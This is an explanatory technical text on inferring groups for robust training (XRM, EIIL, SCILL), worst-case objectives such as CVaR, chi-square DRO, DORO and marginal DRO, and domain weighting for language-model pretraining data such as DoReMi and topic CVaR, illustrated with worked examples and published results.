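With $k$ classes and a confidence of $p$, the probability of replacement in step 3 is

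$$\Big(p-\frac1k\Big)\frac{k}{k-1}.$$

For two classes this probability equals $2p-1$, so a network changes the label 80% of the time when it is 90% confident and never when it is 50% confident.

Changing the labels makes the networks rely more on the shortcut. If one network is confident that a waterbird on land is a landbird, the other network will probably be trained to label that image "landbird", which strengthens the link between land and landbirds. Pezeshki and colleagues found that the method needs both the label changes and the separate halves.

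Splitting the data in half also solves the problem of memorisation. In the example with 1,000 images, if each network memorised its own half but used the shortcut on the other half, the two would together make all 140 errors. These would still include the errors on mislabelled examples.

To choose the networks' settings, Pezeshki and colleagues take those with the most changed labels at the end of training, which requires no group labels. The trained networks also assign validation examples to domains, so the second model's settings do not need group labels either. Combining each class with each inferred domain gives the groups for group DRO. The table compares worst-group accuracy when group DRO uses the classes alone, the recorded groups or the inferred ones:

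| Dataset | Classes alone | Recorded groups | XRM groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 71.7% | 88.0% | 86.1% |
| CelebA | 67.8% | 88.7% | 88.5% |
| MultiNLI | 68.9% | 75.3% | 72.8% |
| CivilComments | 65.5% | 73.7% | 70.1% |
| MetaShift (images) | 75.4% | 81.8% | 78.8% |
| ImageNetBG (images) | 78.4% | 77.6% | 75.5% |
| Colored MNIST | 10.0% | 10.2% | 69.5% |

XRM's average over the seven datasets is 77.3%, compared with 70.8% for the recorded groups, but the whole advantage comes from Colored MNIST. There, colour predicts the label well in both recorded domains, so minimising the worst loss does not discourage its use. On each of the other six datasets the recorded groups did better, by 2.2 points on average. (For the first four datasets, the paper's text gives averages of 80.4% for XRM and 80.6% for recorded groups, but its table gives 79.4% and 81.4%.)

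CORAL was also trained with the domains XRM inferred. On camera-trap images, its average accuracy was 49.6% with XRM's domains and 48.5% with the recorded ones, compared with 47.0% for ERM. On DomainNet, a large collection of images in several styles, CORAL did clearly better with the recorded domains (42.0%) than with XRM's (35.9%).

### Other ways to use a first model

Three related methods differ in what they take from the first model and what they do with it:

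| Method | What identifies the hard cases | What happens next |
|---|---|---|
| Learning from failure (LfF) | losses of a deliberately biased model, updated throughout training | weighted ERM |
| GEORGE | clusters of the model's features within each class | group DRO on the clusters |
| Heterogeneous risk minimisation | clusters based on how the label depends on features that look unstable | invariant learning, which updates the list of unstable features |

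LfF trains its two models together. The biased model $f_B$ uses a loss that multiplies the usual gradient for each example by $p^q$, where $p$ is the probability it gives to the recorded label and $q$ is a setting between 0 and 1. With $q=0.5$, an example at $p=0.9$ keeps 95% of its gradient and one at $p=0.1$ keeps 32%, so the biased model concentrates on examples it already finds easy. The weight of an example for the second model, $f_D$, is

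$$\frac{\log f_B(y\mid x)}{\log f_B(y\mid x)+\log f_D(y\mid x)}.$$

If the biased model gives the recorded label a probability of 5% and the second model gives it 50%, the example's weight is 0.81. If the probabilities are 99% and 90%, the weight is 0.09. In Liu and colleagues' experiments, LfF reached 78.0% worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds and 77.2% on CelebA, below JTT on both.

GEORGE could still find useful groups after the first model has memorised its training data, if the features of, say, waterbirds on land and waterbirds on water still form separate clusters. But clusters can also reflect differences unrelated to the model's mistakes, such as the bird's species. Heterogeneous risk minimisation must be able to sort input features into stable and unstable ones, so it suits tabular data better than raw images.

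### Reference models that are too good or too weak

Creager and colleagues tested how much EIIL depends on its reference model by changing the share of flipped labels in Colored MNIST. Colour agrees with the label 85% of the time in the pooled data, so the digit is the better predictor when fewer than 15% of the labels are flipped. With more than 20% flipped, EIIL matched or beat IRM with the recorded domains. Between 10% and 20%, it was worse than IRM but better than ERM. Below 10%, ERM did well and EIIL failed, because the reference model had learned the digit. When they programmed the reference model to use only colour, EIIL did well whatever share of labels was flipped, so the failure came from the reference model rather than the search for domains.

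XRM makes a slightly different assumption, that the shortcut is easier to learn than the invariant feature. Pezeshki and colleagues tested it on four versions of Colored MNIST, varying which feature was invariant and which was the stronger predictor. XRM did well when the digit was invariant, and ERM did well when the colour was. The results depended on colour being easier to learn than the digit, so XRM can work even if the shortcut is the weaker predictor. But like EIIL, it fails when the easier feature is the invariant one.

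If most of the reference model's errors are mislabelled or ambiguous examples, it has probably learned the right feature and is too good for this purpose. Lower validation accuracy after the second stage doesn't show this, because accuracy can also fall when the method works. In the Colored MNIST experiment where EIIL worked, its training accuracy was 73.7%, compared with 86.3% for ERM.

A reference model that is too weak instead produces an error set with many ordinary examples, or mostly one class. JTT's worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds was high when the reference model trained for 40 to 60 passes and lower when it trained for much less or much more. On CivilComments, toxic comments were about 8.5 times as common in the error set as in the training data, whichever demographic group they mentioned. The errors therefore mainly separated toxic from non-toxic comments, and JTT's gain probably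 came from balancing the classes. Liu and colleagues note that balancing the classes alone works about as well as group DRO on this dataset.

Label noise can make group DRO fail much as IRM does when it collapses. In the example with 1,000 images, 95 of the 140 errors are mislabelled, so a classifier that uses the invariant feature is wrong on 68% of the error group. Random guessing is wrong on 50% of every group, so its worst-group error is lower. The warning sign is again a loss that stays near 0.69, here in every group. Checking a sample of the errors for wrong labels may reveal the cause.

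### Several shortcuts and unequal classes

A reference model can depend entirely on spurious features and still produce a bad division. Chen, Xiong and colleagues (2022), in *When Does Group Invariant Learning Survive Spurious Correlations?*, give two criteria that inferred groups must meet before invariant learning can remove every shortcut:

- *Falsity exposure.* No informative function of the spurious features may have the same relation to the label in every group.
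- *Label balance.* The ratio between the classes must be the same in every group.

They assume that the label affects the spurious features, and that these are independent of the invariant features once the label is known.

Two shortcuts are enough to violate the first criterion. Suppose the colour of an image agrees with the label 90% of the time and a patch in its corner agrees 80% of the time, independently of each other for a given label. Colour is the stronger cue, so the reference model follows it whenever the two disagree. Dividing the data by the model's errors therefore puts all the images with a misleading colour in one group. The patch agrees with the label 80% of the time in both groups, so it looks invariant, and Chen and colleagues prove that the second model will then rely on it.

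The second criterion often fails on real data. For MultiNLI, EIIL produced one group with 2.87 examples of the first class for every example of the second, and another with 0.17.

Chen and colleagues' own method, SCILL, divides the data by the reference model's predictions instead of its errors. It splits a group at the median prediction whenever a statistical test shows that predictions still differ between the classes within that group. In the example, this would ideally produce four groups, one for each combination of colour and patch. Neither shortcut would vary within a group, so neither could help predict the label there.

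These groups have very unequal class proportions, which SCILL corrects by weighting each example by $P(Y=y)/P(Y=y\mid g)$, where $g$ is its group. Suppose the digit agrees with the label 75% of the time in each class. Where colour and patch both indicate class 1, 97.3% of examples belong to that class, and a digit that indicates class 1 is right 99% of the time. Where both indicate class 0, a digit that indicates class 1 is right only 8% of the time, so without weighting the digit would look extremely unstable. After weighting, it is right 75% of the time in both groups.

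Chen and colleagues tested this on digits with a misleading colour and a misleading patch, where the best possible invariant classifier scores 75%. They used IRM for the second stage and chose the settings in two ways:

| Test accuracy | ERM | EIIL | SCILL | SCILL without weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Settings chosen on data like the training set | 50.6% | 50.6% | 62.5% | 51.0% |
| Settings chosen on data like the test set | 54.5% | 63.6% | 67.5% | 53.5% |

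EIIL did no better than ERM when the settings were chosen using data like the training set. On a language test designed to catch models that treat shared words as a sign that one sentence follows from another, SCILL scored 69.1%, compared with 65.4% for EIIL and 64.9% for ERM. Balancing the classes in EIIL's groups gave 63.9%, so meeting the second criterion alone did not help.

The proof for SCILL requires a reference model that uses only spurious features and predicts as well as those features allow. A model trained by ERM may also use the invariant feature. Replacing the ERM model with the true spurious predictor raised SCILL's accuracy on the digits from 67.5% to 70.2%, with settings chosen on data like the test set.

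### Dynamical systems, graphs and medical images

Recent methods for other kinds of data replace the biased reference model with different assumptions. Liu, He and colleagues (2025), in *Environment Inference for Learning Generalizable Dynamical System*, study systems that change over time, such as populations of predators and prey. They assume that each recorded trajectory follows one of several laws, which have a part in common. Their method, DynaInfer, trains one predictor for each supposed domain, and the predictors share some components. It assigns each trajectory to the predictor with the lowest error on it, retrains the predictors and repeats.

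DynaInfer uses a model's errors to infer which law a trajectory follows, whereas EIIL uses them to find where a shortcut fails. Their aims also differ, since DynaInfer keeps a separate predictor for each domain and uses the start of a new trajectory to choose between them.

On a predator–prey system with nine domains, the mean squared error was 0.074 when all trajectories were treated as one domain, 0.00008 with the domains DynaInfer inferred and 0.00007 with the true ones. Two other base models had errors several times higher with inferred domains than with true ones, but still far lower than with a single domain. DynaInfer generally did best when the assumed number of domains was correct. Assuming too few increased the error, while assuming too many did little harm.

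*Implicit Feature Reweighting for Label-Free Graph Generalization* (Yao, Xi and colleagues, 2026) describes SCARCE, a method that forms domains for graphs, such as molecules, without using a model's mistakes or even class labels. SCARCE clusters the features of a network trained on unlabelled graphs and treats each cluster as a domain. It then trains an encoder to reconstruct the graphs while making it hard for a discriminator to tell the domains apart. This shrinks the directions in feature space that distinguish the domains. If a direction shrinks to half its length, the final classifier must double its weight on that direction to get the same effect, which quadruples the ℓ2 penalty on that weight.

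SCARCE needs clusters that separate the spurious factor, and the direction it shrinks must differ from the one that predicts the label. A classifier with no penalty on its weights could also undo the shrinking by increasing them. Yao and colleagues tested SCARCE on predicting drug activity for new kinds of molecules, with 5%, 10% or 20% of the training labels. It had the best score among the methods without class labels in 17 of 18 comparisons. With 5% of the labels, it averaged 65.3% on a ranking measure where chance is 50%, compared with 61.2% for the best alternative and 55.9% for the same encoder without the discriminator. They chose the number of clusters using validation data, and the best number varied between tests.

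*Why Invariance is Not Enough for Biomedical Domain Generalization* (Diaz, Golland and colleagues, 2026) presents MaskGen, a method for outlining organs and tumours in three-dimensional scans without inferring domains. It assumes that a frozen model pretrained on synthetic images already provides features that hardly change between scanners and types of scan. MaskGen gives a network both the original scan and these features, and randomly hides some of the input channels during training. Otherwise, the network could rely on the scan's brightness, which is very informative within the training domain but changes in new ones.

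The results are Dice scores, which measure the overlap between predicted and true regions on a scale from 0 to 100. When trained on CT scans of blood vessels in the brain and tested on MRI scans, MaskGen scored 47.8, compared with 24.6 for ERM and 37.6 for the best alternative. It ranked first on four of six datasets. On abdominal MRI scans from a different imaging phase, MaskGen scored 46.0, lower than the 50.3 of a method based on strong image augmentation.

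The stable features were not enough by themselves. On validation scans of brain tumours, they scored 41.3, rising to 41.7 with the original scan added and 47.2 with random hiding as well.

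## Worst-case training without any groups

Guessing groups from a model's mistakes works only if the model makes the right kind of mistakes. An alternative is to do without groups and protect every subpopulation above a chosen size. If a model has a low average loss on the 5% of examples with the highest losses, it also has a low average loss on every group, known or unknown, that makes up at least 5% of the data.

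Worst-case training without groups is, like group DRO, a form of distributionally robust optimisation (DRO). It minimises the highest average loss over a set of distributions, called the uncertainty set. This contains either every large enough subpopulation or every distribution within a chosen distance of the training data.

### Conditional value at risk

The *conditional value at risk* at level α, written $\text{CVaR}_\alpha$, is the average loss of the worst share α of the examples. Suppose a model has these ten losses:

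0.1, 0.1, 0.2, 0.2, 0.3, 0.3, 0.4, 0.4, 1.0, 2.0

The average loss is 0.5. With α = 0.2, the worst 20% of examples are the last two, so $\text{CVaR}_{0.2}$ is 1.5. Any group of two or more of these examples has an average loss of at most 1.5.

This definition is awkward to train with, because the worst examples change as the model learns. An equivalent *dual form* replaces the search over subpopulations with a search over a single number η:

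$$\text{CVaR}_\alpha=\min_\eta\Big\{\eta+\frac1\alpha\,\mathbb{E}\big[(\ell-\eta)_+\big]\Big\},$$

where $(\cdot)_+$ turns negative values into zero. At η = 0.4, only the last two losses exceed η, by 0.6 and 1.6. The average excess over all ten examples is 0.22, and 0.4 + 0.22/0.2 = 1.5. Setting η to 0 gives 2.5 and setting it to 2 gives 2.0, so both are worse. Since the model and η both minimise the same expression, gradient descent can train them together. Examples with losses below η have no effect on the gradient.

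### The chi-square ball

The other common uncertainty set contains every distribution $Q$ whose chi-square divergence from the training distribution $P$ is at most $r$:

$$D_{\chi^2}(Q\,\Vert\,P)=\mathbb{E}_P\Big[\Big(\frac{dQ}{dP}-1\Big)^2\Big]\le r.$$

The ratio $dQ/dP$ measures how much more common an example is under $Q$ than in training. The dual form is

$$\min_\eta\Big\{\eta+\sqrt{1+r}\,\sqrt{\mathbb{E}\big[(\ell-\eta)_+^2\big]}\Big\}.$$

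Because of the square, examples get more weight the further their loss is above η.

Hashimoto, Srivastava and colleagues (2018), in *Fairness Without Demographics in Repeated Loss Minimization*, prove that a radius of $(1/\alpha-1)^2$ covers every group with a share of at least α. (The multiplier in their dual form belongs to a definition that halves the divergence.) For α below one half, a smaller radius of $1/\alpha-1$ is enough. No example can be more than $1/\alpha$ times as common in such a group as in the pooled data, so the average squared ratio is at most $1/\alpha$. The choice matters for the ten losses:

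| Objective | Value | Weight on the loss of 2.0 | Weight on the loss of 1.0 | Weight on each loss of 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average | 0.50 | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| CVaR, α = 0.2 | 1.50 | 50% | 50% | 0% |
| Chi-square, r = 4 | 1.60 | 65% | 27% | 4% |
| Chi-square, r = 16 | 2.00 | 100% | 0% | 0% |

With the larger radius, the objective depends on a single example.

### Random label noise

High losses can also come from wrong labels. In Colored MNIST, a quarter of the labels are randomly flipped. Suppose a model sees only the digit and assigns a probability $p$ above 0.5 to the class the digit indicates. The loss is $-\log p$ on correctly labelled images and $-\log(1-p)$ on mislabelled ones, so the worst quarter of the examples is exactly the mislabelled quarter. At $p=0.99$, $\text{CVaR}_{0.25}$ is 4.6. Only lowering $p$ reduces it, and the minimum is at $p=0.5$, where the model ignores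 the digit.

A larger α dilutes the mislabelled images with correctly labelled ones:

| α | Mislabelled share of the worst examples | Best $p$ | Average loss | CVaR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (ERM) | 25% | 75% | 0.562 | 0.562 |
| 0.8 | 31% | 69% | 0.572 | 0.621 |
| 0.6 | 42% | 58% | 0.623 | 0.679 |
| 0.5 or less | 50% or more | 50% | 0.693 | 0.693 |

Adding the colour does not solve the problem. The best classifier for the pooled data is wrong on 15% of the images. If α is at most 30%, twice that error rate, some subpopulation of the permitted size has equally common labels for every combination of digit and colour, and no model can get an average loss below 0.693 on it. Covering the test domain requires an α of at most 1/6, because images with a misleading colour make up 90% of that domain and 15% of the training data. So for every α small enough to cover the test domain, a model that outputs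 50% for every image has the lowest worst-case loss.

In *DORO*, Zhai, Dan and colleagues (2021) examined the effect of noise using COMPAS, a dataset for predicting whether defendants will reoffend. CVaR and chi-square training were both less accurate than ERM, and their accuracy fluctuated during training. The researchers then trained an ERM model, removed the 200 examples with the highest losses, and repeated this until they had removed 1,000 of the 5,049 examples. After this, both DRO methods did well. Flipping 20% of the remaining labels made both methods much worse again but barely affected ERM. The label flips are stronger evidence that noise harms DRO, because removing high-loss examples also removes correctly labelled ones that are merely difficult.

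### Minorities that shrink between training rounds

Hashimoto and colleagues studied services that retrain their models on data from their users. People who get poor results tend to leave, so a badly served minority contributes less data to the next model, which may then serve it even worse.

In their simulation, two groups each gain 1,000 users per round, and the share of users who stay equals the classifier's accuracy on their group. One linear classifier works well for both groups, but the best classifier for either group alone is right only half the time on the other. Random fluctuations eventually make one group slightly larger, and ERM starts to fit that group better. Once the classifier is perfect for the larger group, that group grows by 1,000 users per round, while the other levels off at 2,000. In most runs, ERM's accuracy on the minority fell rapidly after about 300 rounds. Chi-square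 training kept it at about 80%.

The theoretical argument assumes that every group starts with more than a known minimum share of the users, that the same holds among new users, and that fewer people leave when their loss is lower. If the robust loss is low enough, every group's loss is low too. Enough members of each group then stay to keep its share above the minimum, so the argument applies again in the next round. Hashimoto and colleagues admit that it is hard to check in practice whether the robust loss is low enough.

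They also tested the method on autocomplete systems trained on tweets in African-American English and Standard American English. They trained ERM and DRO versions on five mixtures of the two dialects, then had 1,000 crowd workers each retype ten tweets and say whether they would keep using the system. They used the answers to simulate later rounds. DRO raised estimated retention for the minority dialect from 70% to 85%, and median satisfaction from 3.7 to 4.0 out of 5, with a slight decrease for the majority. The workers were copying other people's tweets, so their answers may not match those of people who write in the dialect.

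Hashimoto and colleagues advise against using the method for decisions about loans, crime or admissions, because the examples with the highest losses may not correspond to the groups that face discrimination.

### When DRO gives the same classifier as ERM

In *Does Distributionally Robust Supervised Learning Give Robust Classifiers?*, Hu, Niu and colleagues (2016) proved three results suggesting that DRO with divergence balls may not change a classifier's decisions.

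The first concerns the error rate, where every example has a loss of 0 or 1. The worst-case distribution gives more weight to the errors, by an amount that depends only on how many there are. The classifier with the fewest errors on average is therefore also best in the worst case, although classifiers with different average error rates can tie when their worst-case distributions contain only errors.

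Of the two Waterbirds classifiers used to explain group DRO, the background classifier has an error rate of 5% and the bird classifier, which uses only the bird, has 10%. With α = 0.2, their worst-case errors under CVaR are 25% and 50%. With α = 0.012, roughly the share of the smallest group, both are 100%. The bird classifier therefore never has the lower worst-case error under CVaR, although it does under group DRO.

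Models train on a smooth loss instead of the error rate, so the second result covers standard losses such as cross-entropy. It assumes unlimited data and a model that can represent any function. DRO then has a solution that predicts each input's more common label, as ERM would. Reweighting can bring an input's two labels closer to equal frequency, as in the noise example, but it does not make the rarer label the best prediction.

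The third result applies to finite data and any differentiable model with a single output, including neural networks. In the worst-case distribution, an example's weight depends only on its loss. Multiplying each example's gradient by that weight has the same effect as using a steeper loss function, which penalises large mistakes more heavily. If DRO training converges to a solution, ERM with some steeper loss could converge to it too. A steeper loss is more sensitive to outliers, but it gives no particular protection against a change of domain.

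The third result leaves room for improvement, because a steeper loss can change the decisions of a model with limited capacity. On CelebA, Zhai and colleagues measured a worst-group accuracy of 53.9% for ERM and 66.4% for CVaR when they used group labels to choose the settings and the stopping point. When they selected models by average validation accuracy instead, ERM scored 45.8% and CVaR 39.3%.

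### Restricting the worst case to the inputs

Duchi, Hashimoto and Namkoong (2020), in *Distributionally Robust Losses for Latent Covariate Mixtures*, avoid the noise problem by assuming that only the inputs shift, so that $P(Y\mid X)$ is the same in every subpopulation. Their objective, *marginal DRO*, is the CVaR of the expected loss for each input:

$$\min_\eta\Big\{\eta+\frac1\alpha\,\mathbb{E}_X\Big[\big(\mathbb{E}[\ell\mid X]-\eta\big)_+\Big]\Big\}.$$

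In the example with the digit alone, every image has the same expected loss because every image had the same chance of a flipped label. The worst quarter therefore has the same expected loss as the rest, and the best $p$ is 75% for any α.

A regression example illustrates the difference. In it, 85% of the points lie to the right of zero and have noisy labels, while the 15% to the left have noise-free labels and follow a different slope. ERM fits the right-hand side, with an average loss of 0.80 there and 1.00 on the left. The worst examples for ordinary DRO are mostly noisy points on the right. Only marginal DRO finds a line that fits both sides.

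The expected loss for an input is hard to estimate, because most datasets contain each input only once. One solution is to collect labels from several annotators. Otherwise, Duchi and colleagues assume that similar inputs have similar expected losses, and let some of each example's loss move to its neighbours, with a penalty that grows with distance. This smooths away a single high loss surrounded by low ones but preserves a cluster of high losses. The method reduces to ERM when there is no penalty and to ordinary DRO when the penalty is very high.

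The theoretical guarantee is weak in high dimensions. With 50 input features, halving the bound on the estimation error would take about $2^{51}$ times as much data. The method did much better in simulations than this guarantee suggests. With 50 features and more than 1,000 examples, it had a lower worst-case loss than ERM and ordinary DRO. It also typically improved results on difficult subpopulations in three real tasks: judging word similarity, rating wine and predicting reoffending.

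The assumption about $P(Y\mid X)$ excludes many of the shifts that invariance methods address. In Colored MNIST, for example, the probability of each label given the digit and colour changes in the test domain. When the input determines the label, as it does in Waterbirds apart from labelling errors, the exact objective of marginal DRO is the same as that of ordinary CVaR.

Unmeasured causes can also violate this assumption. For example, income may affect reoffending and differ between racial groups with the same recorded crimes. Duchi and colleagues therefore offer a version that assumes an unmeasured variable can change the expected loss by at most δ. Raising δ makes the method more cautious, until it becomes ordinary DRO.

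### Trimming the highest losses

DORO, the method of Zhai and colleagues, drops the fraction ε of examples with the highest losses and applies DRO to the rest. Each training step does this within a batch, finding the best η for the remaining examples before updating the model. With ε = 0.1, DORO drops the 2.0 from the ten losses at the start of the section. The worst 20% of the remaining nine is 1.8 examples, so the objective becomes $(1.0+0.8\times0.4)/1.8=0.73$ instead of 1.5.

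The table gives accuracy on the worst of several overlapping groups:

| Dataset | ERM | CVaR | CVaR with trimming | Chi-square | Chi-square with trimming |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| COMPAS | 68.8% | 68.2% | 69.1% | 67.3% | 69.2% |
| CelebA | 53.9% | 66.4% | 72.2% | 67.8% | 68.3% |
| CivilComments | 64.6% | 63.9% | 68.0% | 65.6% | 67.2% |

Trimming improved both methods on every dataset, though several gains were within the margin of error. It also made training steadier. On CelebA, the standard deviation of CVaR's average accuracy across epochs (passes through the data) was 11.5 points without trimming and 4.0 with it.

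However, a rare group can look just like a set of outliers. Trimming 1% of Waterbirds removes 48 images, all of which could come from the 56 waterbirds on land. The theoretical guarantee does not rule this out. If α and ε are both 1%, it limits a group's loss to about 30σ at best, where σ is the root mean square loss, but the loss of a group that makes up 1% of the data can never exceed 10σ. *Distributionally Robust Optimization with Adversarial Data Contamination* (2025) adds that the trimming algorithm is not guaranteed to converge and can fail even at estimating an average from contaminated data.

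### Limiting how the data can change

Another way to make divergence balls less pessimistic is to restrict which changes count as plausible. Hu and colleagues ask the user to sort the training data into categories, such as classes, places or periods. Their method lets only the proportions of the categories change, within a divergence ball of radius δ. It loses the advantage of needing no groups, but unlike group DRO, it does not have to allow for a test set that contains only the worst category.

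For small δ and a chi-square ball, the objective is the average risk plus $\sqrt\delta$ times the standard deviation of risk across categories. If two equally common categories have error rates of 10% and 30%, the average is 20% and the standard deviation is 10 percentage points. The objective is then about 27% at δ = 0.5, and at δ = 1 it reaches 30%, the error rate of the worse category.

Hu and colleagues compared linear models in 12 tests, using this kind of worst-case error as the measure. The structured method had a lower error than ERM in 11 of them, and DRO without categories had a lower error than ERM in two. In a letter-recognition task, the worst-case error was 36.6% for ERM, 34.7% for DRO without categories and 22.5% for the structured method. The average error was higher with the structured method, at 19.3% compared with 14.3% for ERM.

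The *hierarchical* uncertainty sets of Jo and colleagues also allow changes inside each group:

$$\Big\{\sum_g \beta_g Q_g:\ \beta_g\ge0,\ \sum_g\beta_g=1,\ W_\infty(Q_g,P_g)\le\epsilon_g\Big\}.$$

The weights $\beta_g$ allow any mixture of groups, as in group DRO. The Wasserstein distance $W_\infty$ limits how far any example's features may move. A chi-square ball would not work here because it can only reweight the training examples. If none of the blond men in the training images wear glasses, reweighting cannot add glasses, but moving the features might imitate their effect.

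To a first approximation, moving the features a distance $\epsilon_g$ in the direction that increases the loss fastest adds $\epsilon_g$ times the size of the loss's gradient with respect to the features to the loss. Training on the moved features therefore penalises predictions that change sharply when the features change slightly.

Besides the altered versions of CelebA and Waterbirds, Jo and colleagues tested a Colored MNIST in which the smallest group's images were upright in training and rotated by 90 degrees at test time. Their method reached a worst-group accuracy of 71.8%, compared with 65.9% for group DRO. The group DRO scores varied by about 8 points over only three runs, so the size of the gain is uncertain.

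### Choosing α or the radius

In theory, α should be no larger than the share of the smallest group that needs protection. If a group's share is smaller than α, its loss can be as high as the CVaR multiplied by the ratio of α to that share. With α = 0.2, a group that makes up 1% of the data could have a loss up to 20 times the CVaR.

In practice, an α as small as the smallest group's share of the data often works badly. The smallest group in CelebA is about 0.8% of the training set, but Zhai and colleagues got their best results with α between 0.1 and 0.25. One reason may be that the worst 0.8% of a batch of 400 is only about three images. Noise may be another, because with two classes, constant predictions are optimal when α is below twice the error rate of the best possible classifier. ERM is wrong on about 5% of CelebA test images, so if that is close to the best possible error rate, the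 limit would be roughly 10%.

A developer who doesn't know the smallest group's size can therefore start with a large α and lower it gradually after checking a sample of the highest-loss examples for wrong labels. In simulations by Duchi and colleagues, where noise mattered less, training with α = 0.3 was good enough for a minority of 15%, and the loss stayed within 1.2 times that of the ideal model for every subpopulation size they tested.

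The losses can reveal a bad choice:

| Sign | Likely cause |
|---|---|
| In a two-class problem, almost every loss is near 0.69 | α is too small for the amount of noise |
| The robust loss falls steadily while test accuracy jumps between epochs | outliers have too much influence, so α is too small or trimming too light |
| The robust loss is near zero in training and high on held-out data | the network has memorised the training set |
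| The held-out loss is low for the worst 20% but very high for the worst 1% | α is too large, or the worst 1% have wrong labels |

Picking the α with the lowest CVaR on validation data is unreliable. When Zhai and colleagues used this method to select among CelebA models trained with trimming, worst-group accuracy was 39.8%, compared with 72.2% when they used group labels instead. They conclude that no selection rule can be provably better than average accuracy without some assumption about the groups.

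The trimming share ε has to be large enough to remove the outliers without also removing the minority. On CelebA, with α fixed at 0.2, worst-group accuracy was highest at ε = 0.005 and fell when ε was larger.

The radius δ is easier to choose when categories are available. For the structured sets, Hu and colleagues suggest raising δ until the reduction in the risk's variation across categories no longer justifies the increase in average risk, with both estimated by cross-validation.

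Jo and colleagues choose the radius for changes within groups by creating such changes artificially. They arrange each group's examples along a line by feature similarity, hold out the 20% at one end and then the 20% at the other, and keep the radius that gives the best minority accuracy on the held-out examples. Among the waterbirds on land, most birds at one end had long beaks and most at the other had short ones.

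## Defining and weighting domains in language-model data

Developers of language models collect text from many places and have to decide how to divide it into domains and how much of each to use. A recipe on a cookery blog could count as a web page, food writing or a set of instructions. *Data Strategies for Large Language Models* (2026) describes a domain as one cell in a partition of the text, and points out that a better method of weighting domains can't recover distinctions that the partition has removed.

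### Worst-case training over topics

In *Distributionally Robust Language Modeling*, Oren, Sagawa and colleagues (2019) showed that adding text from other domains can make a model worse. They measured *perplexity*, the exponential of the average loss per word, which is lower for better models. A model trained on Yelp reviews had a perplexity of 32 on new reviews. When news made up 90% of the training text, perplexity on reviews rose to 43.

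*Topic CVaR* applies conditional value at risk to topics instead of single sentences. A topic model, which groups sentences by the words they tend to share, sorted the text into ten topics. Training then minimised the loss on the worst mixture of topics, meaning the one with the highest average loss among those in which no topic is more than $1/\alpha$ times as common as in the training text. Suppose three topics make up 20%, 70% and 10% of the sentences and have losses of 40, 30 and 60. With $\alpha = 0.2$, the worst mixture is 50% the third topic, which is its limit, and 50% the first.

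Some text is harder to predict than other text, however good the model is. Oren and colleagues therefore subtract a baseline from each topic's loss. They estimate this baseline with a simple model that predicts each word from the one before it.

With 10% reviews in the training text, topic CVaR lowered perplexity on reviews by 5.5 points, reversing about half of the increase caused by the added news. It also lowered perplexity by 4 points on hotel reviews from another website. Both changes to ordinary CVaR were necessary. Without topics, perplexity exceeded 80 because the worst sentences could all be ungrammatical. Without the baseline, training concentrated almost entirely on the news, which is harder to predict.

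### DoReMi: using group DRO to choose the data

Xie, Pham and colleagues (2023), in *DoReMi*, used group DRO to set the proportions of a dataset instead of to train the final model. Their procedure is as follows:

1. Train a small *reference model* in the ordinary way, on the dataset's default proportions.
2. Train a second small model, the *proxy*, with group DRO. At each step, raise the weights of the domains where the proxy's loss exceeds the reference model's by the most.
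3. Average the domain weights over all the training steps, and discard the proxy.
4. Sample a new dataset in those proportions, and train a large model on it in the ordinary way.

With $L_i$ for the average loss per token (a word or part of a word) in domain $i$, the proxy's objective is

$$\min_\theta\max_\alpha\sum_{i=1}^{k}\alpha_i\big[L_i(\theta)-L_i(\theta_{\text{ref}})\big].$$

In practice, a token on which the proxy already does better than the reference model counts as zero.

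The reference model's loss is a rough measure of how low the loss in a domain can go. Suppose the losses partway through training are:

| Domain | Proxy's loss | Reference model's loss | Excess |
|---|---|---|---|
| Near-random strings | 5.1 | 5.0 | 0.1 |
| Repetitive forms | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.1 |
| Articles | 3.5 | 3.0 | 0.5 |

Ordinary group DRO would put its weight on the random strings, where the model has almost nothing left to learn. Choosing the domain with the lowest reference loss would favour the forms, which the proxy has almost fully learned. The excess is largest for the articles, where more training should help most. Xie and colleagues found that neither the proxy's loss alone nor the reference model's loss alone worked as well as the difference. However, the excess depends on the reference model, so a domain that the reference model learned badly will seem to have little room for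 improvement.

They tested DoReMi on The Pile, a public collection of text from 22 sources. Both small models had 280 million parameters and the large one had 8 billion, so choosing the proportions took 8% as much computation as training the large model. Some of the proportions changed drastically:

| Source | Default | DoReMi |
|---|---|---|
| Pile-CC (general web pages) | 11.2% | 60.6% |
| Wikipedia | 9.2% | 7.0% |
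| YouTube subtitles | 0.4% | 5.0% |
| PubMed Central (medical papers) | 10.7% | 0.5% |
| ArXiv (scientific papers) | 10.5% | 0.4% |

Average accuracy on five tasks rose by 6.5 percentage points, and the model took 75,000 training steps to match the accuracy that a model trained on the default proportions reached after 200,000. Loss fell in all 22 domains, even those with less data than before. Xie and colleagues suggest that models need few examples of very predictable or very unpredictable text, and that learning from the other text also improves their predictions on these two kinds.

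The gain did not depend on one particular set of weights. A larger proxy, with 1 billion parameters, gave more weight to a different collection of web text, yet its weights let the 8-billion-parameter model match the default's accuracy in almost half the steps. This was despite group DRO having trained the proxy poorly, leaving it worse than an ordinary model of the same size in every domain.

On a second dataset with only eight domains, the first round of DoReMi did about as well as weighting the domains equally. A second round, which used a reference model trained with the first round's domain weights, did as well as weights that other researchers had tuned on the test tasks.

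### Source, topic, format or cluster

Each domain in The Pile is a source of text. Sources are easy to record, but one source may cover many subjects, and two sources may contain nearly the same text. *LLMSurgeon* (2026) estimates the proportions of a model's training data from text the model generates. Its accuracy for one model fell from 95.14% to 42.42% when it treated Common Crawl (a huge collection of web pages) and C4 (a filtered part of that collection) as separate domains.

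Peng, Zhuang and colleagues (2025), in *Unsupervised Topic Models are Data Mixers for Pre-training Language Models*, divided one collection both by its seven sources and into twelve topics. They trained models with 1.3 billion parameters and set the proportions in two ways. *RegMix* trains many small models on random mixtures, fits a regression that predicts performance from the proportions, and picks the mixture with the best prediction. Temperature sampling simply computes each domain's weight from its size. The scores are average accuracy on nine tasks, where uniform sampling got 43.5%:

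| Method | Sources | Topics |
|---|---|---|
| RegMix | 43.9% | 44.4% |
| Temperature sampling | 43.8% | 44.7% |

Raising the shares of science, relationships and health by hand did even better, at 45.2%. But these three topics had helped most in another experiment by the same researchers, on the same nine tasks, so the comparison favours this mix.

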